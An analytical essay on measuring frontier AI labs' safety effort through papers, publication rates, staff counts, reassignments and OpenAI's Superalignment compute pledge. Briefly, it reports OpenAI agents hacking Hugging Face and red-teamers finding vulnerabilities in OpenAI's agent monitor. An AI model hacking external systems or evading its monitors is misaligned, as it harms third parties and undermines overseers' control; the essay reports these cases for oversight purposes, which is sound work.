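| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 | From 2016 (OpenAI), 2021 (Anthropic) or 2023 (DeepMind) to 2025 | January 2023 to May 2026 |
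| Unit | Whole paper | Fraction of a paper | Blog post, or paper for DeepMind | Mostly whole papers |
| Safety | Narrow | Broad, with policy research | A language model's reading of the title | Narrow |
| Google | DeepMind alone until April 2023, then the merged laboratory | All of Google and DeepMind | DeepMind's own index | Google DeepMind |

Depending on the counting rules, a joint paper could add anything from zero to two papers to the laboratories' combined total. For example, a 2024 paper on detecting deception in language models might have a first author from Stanford, two co-authors from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues would count it only if one of the companies' websites linked to it. Strauss and colleagues would credit half of it to OpenAI and a quarter to Google. Stein-Perlman would probably leave it out because it is a collaboration. The fi-le.net analysis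 could count it twice, once as an OpenAI post and once as a DeepMind paper.

Combining different counts can also create a false trend. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers, or about 2.6 a month, while the Future of Life Institute's list has 22 papers for 2023, or about 1.8 a month. Using the first rate for 2022 and the second for 2023 would show safety research falling by more than a quarter in the year after ChatGPT's launch, but the whole drop might come from switching lists.

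Even within one study, Google DeepMind's counts before and after April 2023 may not be directly comparable. Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain until it merged with DeepMind that month and included its researchers afterwards. Safety papers by those researchers would then enter the count, and DeepMind would appear to have expanded its safety research even if nobody had changed what they were working on.

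### A consistent count from 2016

A useful count would start in 2016, OpenAI's first full year, and use the same rules for every year since. It would cover about three years of OpenAI as a nonprofit without outside investors and seven years of DeepMind before its merger with Google Brain. Anthropic would enter in 2021, and a combined total for all three laboratories would account for its founders' move from OpenAI.

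Searching titles for today's safety terms would miss some earlier work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper behind much of the later work on human feedback, has neither "safety" nor "alignment" in its title. It would be more reliable to collect everything the laboratories published and classify it afterwards. The sources would have to include preprints, conference papers, old versions of company websites and specialist blogs. Counting only conference papers would make comparison easier, but would leave out much of the safety research that laboratories post directly online.

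Following citations is another way to find papers, but it can produce false growth. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the ones it confidently judged to be about safety, which produced a database of nearly 4,000 papers. A paper from 2020 can't cite work from 2023, so older papers had fewer chances to be included, and the database's creator expects to have missed some, especially from 2020 and 2021. Readers also pointed out missing work from Transformer Circuits and Distill, two websites that publish interpretability research. Leaving out such sites would undercount labs that publish there instead of on arXiv.

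People who know the field would need to classify the papers without seeing their dates or companies. Otherwise, they might read Anthropic's papers more generously than OpenAI's, or call an old paper capability research because its method later went into a product. Two people should judge each paper independently and publish how often they disagreed. They should also record narrow and broad safety research separately, and mark papers on human feedback so that readers can include or exclude them.

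The count should produce two totals, one crediting the laboratory with each joint paper in full and the other crediting only its share of the authorship. If the totals diverge, the laboratory has probably changed how often it collaborates rather than how much it publishes. Google would need two series covering the whole period, one for DeepMind's own researchers and one for DeepMind and Google Brain combined. After the merger, the first series would require tracing researchers individually, because the company no longer separated the two groups.

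The count should date each paper by its first public version, because a preprint posted in December may appear at a conference the following summer. It should also stop some months before the present, because catalogues take time to add new papers.

The laboratories have published roughly 20 to 40 safety papers in the narrow sense each year since 2023, so a decade's worth would probably number a few hundred, which a small team could read. Calculating safety's share of all papers would take longer because Google publishes so many on other subjects. The team could classify a random sample of those from each year.

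Two separate lists could also help estimate how many papers both had missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake:

estimated total = (papers on list A × papers on list B) ÷ papers on both

If one list had 50 papers, another had 40 and they shared 25, the estimated total would be 80. The two lists together would contain 65 different papers, so about 15 would be missing from both. Someone could try this now with Delaney and colleagues' spreadsheet and Stein-Perlman's, since both cover January 2023 to July 2024. The estimate would probably be too low, because famous papers tend to appear on every list and obscure ones on none. It also would not include research that the laboratories kept to themselves.

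## Work that is done but not published

The number of safety papers a laboratory publishes depends on how much safety research it completes and on its publication rate, the fraction of completed research that it releases to the public:

papers = completed projects × publication rate

A paper count gives only the product of the two. Two invented laboratories can therefore publish the same number of papers for opposite reasons.

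| | Laboratory A, before | Laboratory A, after | Laboratory B, before | Laboratory B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safety projects | 10 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Publication rate | 60% | 25% | 60% | 62.5% |
| Safety papers | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

If one laboratory doubled its safety research but became much more secretive, and another cut its safety research by a fifth but stayed about as open as before, nobody could tell from their publication lists which was which.

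Real counts have the same problem. On the Future of Life Institute's list, the three laboratories' combined output rose from 22 safety papers in 2023 to 38 in 2025, but no outsider knows what share of their finished work they published in either year. If they published 40% in 2023 and 70% in 2025, they completed about 55 projects in each year and their research didn't grow. If the share instead fell from 60% to 30%, their research more than tripled.

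Unpublished work should count in a measure of a lab's safety effort, but not in a measure of what the lab has taught the rest of the field. A secret method for catching deceptive models, for example, takes staff and computing power and may make the lab's own products safer, but researchers elsewhere can't learn from it.

### Google DeepMind's release rules

The most specific evidence of a falling publication rate concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025, Heikkilä and Morris reported in the Financial Times that the laboratory had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they based their report on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Nolan adds in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*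 (2026) that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, meant to stop competitors from benefiting.

Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind, besides protecting trade secrets, had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Withholding such work could affect safety research especially, because much of it involves looking for flaws in models.

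DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. Nolan does not report that DeepMind denied the embargo. Two months before the Financial Times story, Google (2025) had promised to keep sharing what it learned "through the publication of reports like this", along with discussion and collaboration. Google could keep that promise by publishing official reports even if it turned down more of its scientists' papers.

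Google was vetting sensitive research before ChatGPT existed. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had introduced a "sensitive topics" review for studies. ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that, after Google ousted two prominent researchers and rejected their work, executives at Google Research, the division that then included Google Brain, promised staff a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Some of this caution may have carried over to DeepMind when it merged with Google Brain in 2023. The 2020 date is evidence against the idea that the chatbot race created Google's secrecy, though Google already had commercial reasons to avoid embarrassment because it had a search business to protect.

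None of these accounts includes the number of papers the 2025 rules stopped, or how many of those were about safety, but the effect wouldn't have to be large to matter. DeepMind's safety papers fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, and a drop in the publication rate from 60% to about 42% would explain the whole decline.

An embargo can also cause a temporary dip in publications. Suppose a laboratory finishes one paper a month and in January begins holding each new paper for six months. It publishes 6 papers that year instead of 12, then returns to 12 the next year, with no change in its research. DeepMind's 7 safety papers in the first five months of 2026 would fit such a recovery, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the reported embargo covered only some papers.

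Strict publication rules might eventually reduce how much research is done as well as how much is published. DeepMind began losing more researchers to competitors over the same period, and analysts at Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI hiring, told Nolan that the rules may have weakened the lab's appeal to people who want to publish. DeepMind staff also blamed better-paid offers elsewhere and falling morale, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

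### Allegations and denials at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, left in 2024 and said the constraints on publishing had "become too much". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". If he is right, commercial success can lower a lab's publication rate without anyone ordering a cover-up, because a famous company has more to lose from each paper and so has more people check it before release.

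In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. The four said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo. The team's head reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who was responsible for the company's public standing. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

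In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside researcher. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with the outside researcher and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns, which it repeated in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

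Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the firings could affect openness in either case. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. Researchers who fear for their jobs may stop proposing papers on delicate subjects, and those papers would not appear in any record of refused papers.

The three episodes concern policy research, economic research and the handling of confidential information. They make it plausible that OpenAI's publication rate fell, particularly for safety research in the broad sense. None is a known case of OpenAI refusing to release a finished paper on safety in the narrow sense.

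### Anthropic's selective openness

In March 2023, the month it released Claude, Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* that it generally doesn't publish capability research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had concentrated on releasing a steady stream of safety research instead.

Because the policy mainly holds back capability research, safety probably makes up a larger share of Anthropic's papers than of its work. The policy may have begun as a sincere precaution, but it also protects trade secrets, so it now serves Anthropic's commercial interests equally well.

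Two of Anthropic's statements about its safety work do not commit it to publishing all its safety research, or any fixed part of it. Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that it shares "some of these research findings" on emerging risks through two specialist blogs. It also says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals, that it hopes other developers will take inspiration from those goals and publish their own.

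### Research that appears outside papers

Some of the work missing from paper counts is public. Developers release a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it, what dangers they found and what safeguards they added. Anthropic says its cards especially assess capabilities that could be both useful and dangerous. In February 2026 it published the first risk report under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. These reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months, cover a few catastrophic risks in more depth than the system cards.

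A system card can contain original research, such as a new test for deception. The Future of Life Institute's list leaves out system cards, so a laboratory that moves an experiment from a paper to a system card appears to have done less safety research. Counting the cards would instead overstate the research, because a laboratory publishes more cards when it releases more models.

Page length is also a poor measure, because a short card that explains one discovery well can add more to safety research than a hundred pages of routine scores. A card may grow because researchers ran new experiments, because they repeated old tests on several versions of a model, or because a law required more disclosure. To compare an early card with one from 2026, a reader would need to count the separate dangers tested and the new tests, then check whether the descriptions were detailed enough for someone else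 to repeat the work.

Incident reports are even harder to interpret, because a laboratory whose agents misbehave more often will have more incidents to write about. A rise in reports may therefore mean that safety is getting worse. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers investigated by reading the agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes while solving a problem. According to Hindustan Times, METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, conducted its own limited inquiry and published a report. Investigations like these can still reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for.

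Blogs add a lot of material. In May 2026, Anthropic's research pages listed 51 posts from its alignment team, 35 from its interpretability team and 38 from its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find what they can do. That makes 124 posts, against 46 Anthropic papers on the Future of Life Institute's list from 2023 to May 2026. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a post may only announce a paper and some posts may date from before 2023.

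Other entries on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* are clearly research. Researchers describe training language models to answer questions about their own internal activity, then testing whether the answers could reveal bad behaviour introduced in later training. The blog also announces the free release of a model organism, a model with a deliberate flaw that others can practise finding. Outsiders can run their own experiments on it, which may be more useful to them than another paper, but a count of papers would not include the release.

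### What outsiders may print

Laboratories also often control what independent evaluators can publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR private information and then approved which parts it could disclose.

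Approval doesn't necessarily mean a company hid bad news. After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato, who worked on it, listed what had been cut: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but METR had seen the full material and had its own reputation at stake.

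It can be hard to judge why a company withholds findings. In a case from October 2026, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR, and OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share. Publishing an unrepaired weakness in a monitor could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent avoid detection. It could also embarrass OpenAI, so readers cannot tell from the redactions alone why OpenAI made them.

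### Telling the reasons apart

Laboratories have good reasons to keep some safety research private. A paper on getting past a model's safeguards may double as instructions for doing so, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous questions and answers. Companies may also withhold work to protect a profitable technique or avoid bad publicity. Some papers may wait months because the few people qualified to approve them are busy. Each explanation predicts somewhat different behaviour.

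| Reason for withholding | What the laboratory would probably do |
|---|---|
| Security or misuse | Remove the dangerous details, publish the general finding, and release more once it has fixed the weakness |
| Commercial advantage | Hold back useful techniques even when they are harmless, and release them once competitors have caught up |
| Reputation | Publish favourable results and withhold unfavourable ones from equally dangerous tests |
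| Slow review | Delay good and bad news alike, and publish faster after hiring more reviewers |

Private sharing can also help show why a lab withholds research. A lab worried only about misuse could still give its findings to trusted safety teams at rival companies, while one protecting a commercial lead would keep them from rivals above all. The two motives can be hard to distinguish, however, because a leaked model design could help both a competitor and a hostile government. For example, Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic recently offered METR staff access similar to an employee's but excluded model architectures, the internal designs of its models, because of the high risk of leaks.

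By these standards, the reported rules at Google DeepMind seem to serve Google's business and reputation more than safety. An embargo based on strategic value does little to prevent misuse, and withholding results because they make Google's model look bad does nothing to prevent it. This judgement depends on the scientists' description of the rules, which DeepMind hasn't published in full.

Outsiders can judge a lab's redactions much better when they can read both versions of a document. When Anthropic prepared a pilot risk report in 2025, it gave its reviewers at METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR (2025) commented publicly on the company's choice of redactions. The arrangement covered only a document that Anthropic had already decided to publish, so METR couldn't learn from it about projects that never reached the drafting stage.

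To measure the publication rate, a lab would have to record every safety project when it begins, as medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. An outside reviewer could inspect the record in confidence, including the reason for withholding or delaying each project. The lab could then publish yearly totals, such as 20 projects completed, 5 published, 9 delayed and 6 withheld, without revealing the unpublished findings.

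## Counting safety staff

A count of safety staff could capture research that labs don't publish, although it measures effort rather than discoveries. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release such a count. Outsiders have made two estimates, which differ several-fold, and former employees and the companies have described some arrivals and departures.

### The Glass.ai estimate

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the labs for staffing figures. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, and published its findings in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. It placed 119 of the 373 at Anthropic, and Olson doesn't break down the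 other 254 by company.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work, such as aligning models with human values, keeping systems secure and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Its total covers safety staff in general, including people who build or run safeguards without doing any research.

A count this broad could easily include too many people. Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people, usually outsiders, to report flaws. Few bounty hunters work full time for one company, so they fit poorly with Olson's description of the 373. Including them also inflates the percentage if they are counted among the safety staff but not among the 11,000 employees.

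Olson acknowledges that the analysis probably also missed some staff at every company. Many technical employees have a title such as "member of technical staff", which doesn't show what they work on. Glass.ai tried to include the relevant ones, but it had to rely on what they or others had put online, so a safety researcher with a bare profile, or none, would be hard to find.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company.

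Anthropic has a point about safety work spread across teams. If 400 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would contribute 40 full-time equivalents (FTEs), yet a search of online profiles might find none of them. But the companies have payroll records and could publish a figure with the definition they used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been no more specific than saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He included informing the public and advocating regulation in those efforts. The three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cover AI's role in research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power, but not the number of safety staff.

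Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true total would be 746, or less than 7% of the workforce. But a count from a single month can't show whether the number was rising or falling.

### A narrower count

In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated how many people worked on AI safety worldwide, including about 40 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, for a total of 85 at the three laboratories. He also listed 10 FTEs each at OpenAI and DeepMind working on AI governance, which covers the policies and institutions that control AI.

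McAleese counted teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. One of his methods was to estimate a lab's staff from its research agenda and published work. His estimates therefore share a weakness with paper counts, because a lab that withholds more of its research will seem to have fewer researchers.

One reader was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating them, because both companies had grown rapidly and many of their staff might work on safety some of the time. He also agreed with another critic, who argued that he was counting people at organisations known for safety and so missed researchers who did similar work without calling it safety.

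The two counts would treat many employees differently.

| Invented employee | Glass.ai | McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher on a full-time interpretability team | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer who maintains a jailbreak filter | Yes | Probably not |
| Security engineer who protects models from theft | Yes | Probably not |
| Safety fellow on a temporary contract | Yes | Perhaps |
| Researcher who trains new models and spends one day a week on safety | Probably not | No |

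Glass.ai estimates that Anthropic has 119 safety staff, and McAleese estimates 40. Both could be roughly right, because they define safety staff differently. A laboratory with 40 interpretability researchers, 50 filter engineers and 29 security engineers would have 119 safety staff by Glass.ai's definition and 40 by McAleese's. Treating the two estimates as a series would make it look as if Anthropic had tripled its safety staff within months.

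Tracking safety staff numbers over time would require using the same method at several dates. Glass.ai could repeat its search each March, and the change from year to year would probably be more reliable than any one total, because many of the same errors would recur. Researchers could also estimate earlier numbers, such as how many safety staff OpenAI had in 2018, because LinkedIn profiles usually list past jobs with dates. Some people rewrite or delete old entries, so these estimates would be rough but still useful.

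### Anthropic's total staff

Anthropic's total staff is easier to establish. The company had around 40 people in April 2022 and approximately 5,300 in September 2026, and its revenue figures allow an estimate for September 2025. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the latest 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before. Dividing Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion for the 12 months to September 2026 by $6.6 million gives about 5,300 employees, which matches the known total. The same calculation for the previous 12 months, when revenue was roughly $2.7 billion, gives about 1,900.

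Anthropic probably had between 1,900 and 5,300 employees when Olson published her column in March 2026, so the 119 safety staff would have been between 2% and 6% of the total.

This is enough to tell which way the number and share of safety staff at Anthropic moved. Even if all 40 people there in April 2022 had worked on safety, Glass.ai's count of 119 would be about three times as many. The number must have risen unless Glass.ai overcounted about threefold.

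The share of Anthropic's staff working on safety almost certainly fell after 2022. If Glass.ai's count was right, the share fell as long as at least three of the 40 people in 2022 worked on safety. If Anthropic had four times as many safety staff as Glass.ai found, the share still fell as long as at least 11 of the 40 did. The actual number was probably higher, because *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community and that the company had a safety team before it had a product.

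Anthropic doesn't publish its number of capability researchers, which would show whether safety research also declined relative to capability research.

### Departures from OpenAI

The estimates so far are of stocks, meaning the number of people at a given time. Departures are flows, and they change the stock only in combination with arrivals:

staff at the end = staff at the start + arrivals − departures

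Arrivals include transfers from other teams as well as new hires, and departures include transfers out.

The best-known figure for departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 remained by late August, a loss of about 47%. Besides Leike and Sutskever, those who left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and seven other researchers whom Goldman names.

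Kokotajlo tracked a particular group of people, so his count of 16 doesn't include anyone OpenAI hired to replace those who left. If OpenAI had hired 14 replacements, it would have had as many AGI safety staff as before, though with much less experience. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record but gave no numbers. Kokotajlo had also been gone for four months, so he couldn't observe the later departures from inside. He counted only people who worked on AGI safety, not those working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models.

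McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI in 2025 is close to Kokotajlo's 16, but they used different definitions, so the match may be a coincidence. It is also possible that the figures are close because OpenAI never replaced the people it lost.

Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" while OpenAI shifted its focus toward products. He knows the company first-hand, but he told Goldman that he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. Leike also complained that his team was short of computing power.

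Some of those who left kept doing the same work at another lab, and such moves change each company's total but not the combined one. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) lists Leike as Anthropic's alignment science lead. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, later joined Leike's team. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

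Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, quit in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Olson's column. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns. Nolan reports that Coxon joined a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

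These resignations are good evidence that some well-informed people were unhappy, but they are a poor measure of the size of safety teams. A researcher who quits in protest makes the news, while the person hired to replace them usually doesn't, so a list of departures compiled from press reports will exaggerate the net loss.

### The teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI has dissolved three teams that often feature in the argument over its safety work. They did quite different things.

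| Team | End | Work | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Both leaders left, and some members moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Miles Brundage, its leader, left, and the others moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission inside and outside the company | Joshua Achiam, its leader, became chief futurist, and the others moved to other teams |

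Only the Superalignment team was mainly doing safety research in the narrow sense. OpenAI lost people when the team ended, but the research didn't stop completely. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. How much of their time they spent on those projects is unknown. A researcher who goes from working only on safety to spending 30% of the week on it still counts as one person, although the company has lost 0.7 of an FTE in safety research. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee that May, but it was there to advise on company decisions, so it didn't replace the missing researchers.

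AGI Readiness worked mostly on policy, so closing it could count as a reduction in safety research only under a very broad definition. Its economists moved to the economic research team, which Tom Cunningham later accused of drifting into advocacy. People who keep the same subject after a reorganisation may still have less freedom in what they conclude about it.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which had only a handful of members, worked to keep the company and the public focused on OpenAI's mission. It did not study how models behave, so counting its closure as a loss of alignment research would be a mistake.

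### Job postings

Job advertisements are public and have dates, so they offer another way to see where a company is expanding. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed open roles at the laboratories in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
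| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The rise in sales hiring is strong evidence of commercialization but only indirect evidence about safety, because Denain and Hutcheson don't report safety as a separate category. They report that OpenAI's 21 openings for work on computer chips made up 3% of its listings, which implies roughly 700 listings in total. On that estimate, about 50 openings were for research of any kind, compared with nearly 200 for sales.

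A company's research staff can grow even when research roles are a low share of its openings. If a company with 2,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, hires 1,000 more people and 12% of the new hires are researchers, it ends up with 520 researchers. That is an increase of 30%, although their share of the staff falls from 20% to about 17%.

Comparisons between companies are also awkward. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, its family of AI models, so Google DeepMind has little need to advertise for salespeople. DeepMind's workforce of about 4,000, the figure in Olson's column, therefore also leaves out many of the people who sell its work. If DeepMind and Anthropic had safety teams and research departments of the same size, safety would make up a larger share of DeepMind's staff only because its salespeople are employed elsewhere in Google.

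Denain and Hutcheson caution that one job listing may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. A company may also advertise heavily because people keep leaving. Counting the safety roles on old versions of the labs' careers pages each year would still help show when each company was trying to expand its teams. The count would miss staff who transferred from other teams, as many did at Anthropic in 2026.

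### Anthropic's reassignments in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. On 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced another round of reassignments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed new laws for frontier AI and presented Anthropic's recent actions as first steps toward following them voluntarily.

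Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first and broadest stage of a model's training) and inference (running trained models) teams. The company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

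Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, describes the same plan as reassigning more than 100 engineers to Anthropic's "safety team". Mathur's list of projects suggests a mixture of research and engineering, so the figure may not mean 100 new safety researchers. Neither report gives the number of people going to each kind of work.

Much of the security work probably isn't research. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make it harder to steal its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model operates. Protecting the weights serves safety in the narrow sense, but fixing known types of software flaws is routine work.

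Some of the other projects are closer to research. Anthropic is changing its training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment, and it is assessing whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. People from the reinforcement learning and pre-training teams are well placed to do this work because they know how training shapes a model's behaviour. Someone who discovers why a training environment encourages deception is doing safety research, whatever team they came from.

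The total depends heavily on who is counted. Adding the 150 product engineers and the 100 people in the November round to Glass.ai's 119 would give Anthropic 369 safety staff, almost as many as Glass.ai found at all four companies. If only people doing new research were counted, the total might rise by a few dozen, or hardly at all.

The length of the transfers also matters. If 100 people worked on safety only during the six-week delay, they would contribute 600 weeks of work, or about 12 FTEs over a year. If they stayed, they would contribute 100 FTEs every year. A headcount taken in December would be the same in either case.

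The two rounds would also affect the ratio of safety to capability research differently, because moving someone from pre-training to alignment research reduces the number of capability researchers and moving a product engineer to security does not.

Anthropic made these moves in the year of its stock market listing and its fastest growth in dollar revenue, so they are a serious counterexample to the idea that a company under heavy commercial pressure will always take people away from safety. They are weaker evidence about the company's overall priorities, since 250 people make up less than 5% of its staff.

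### Staff who work with AI agents

Headcounts are also becoming harder to compare over time, because employees increasingly direct AI agents instead of doing all the work themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did, and that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of its hiring. A safety team could therefore expand its research without adding staff.

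But six hours of agent work are not equivalent to six hours of a researcher's time. Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck, and estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Safety researchers may need to check results especially carefully if the agents running the experiments are built on the models under study. An FTE in 2026 may produce more research than one in 2022, but nobody has measured how much more. The extra output also depends on how much computing power researchers have for their agents and experiments.

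## Compute promised to safety and compute delivered

Safety research requires computing power (compute) as well as staff. To test whether a training method makes models deceptive, for example, researchers have to train models and run them many times, on scarce chips that other teams want for new models and paying customers. How a lab divides its compute can therefore reveal priorities that a count of papers or staff would miss. Labs seldom publish that division. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023, and people still disagree about what OpenAI promised and whether it kept the promise.

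### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Leike, on 5 July 2023, seven months after it released ChatGPT. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Most of Leike's earlier alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), so the new team partly regrouped people who already did safety research.

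According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), training on human feedback won't work for AI systems much smarter than people, because people won't be able to supervise them reliably. The team therefore planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then rely on "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The researchers would use AI systems to help judge other AI systems and automate the search for bad behaviour. They would also train misaligned models on purpose to check that their methods could catch them.

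OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", as AIwire reported.

### What the team received

OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, when it had about 25 members. Within days, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The article cited a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work, who also said OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter.

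Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra time on the company's chips between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

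OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, and his sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Two former employees made similar complaints under their own names. When he resigned, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

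In an April 2026 investigation of OpenAI, the New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The summary doesn't make clear whether that is a share of OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later. If it is a share of chip-hours, the team's share of actual computing power was even smaller, because an old chip does less work per hour than a new one.

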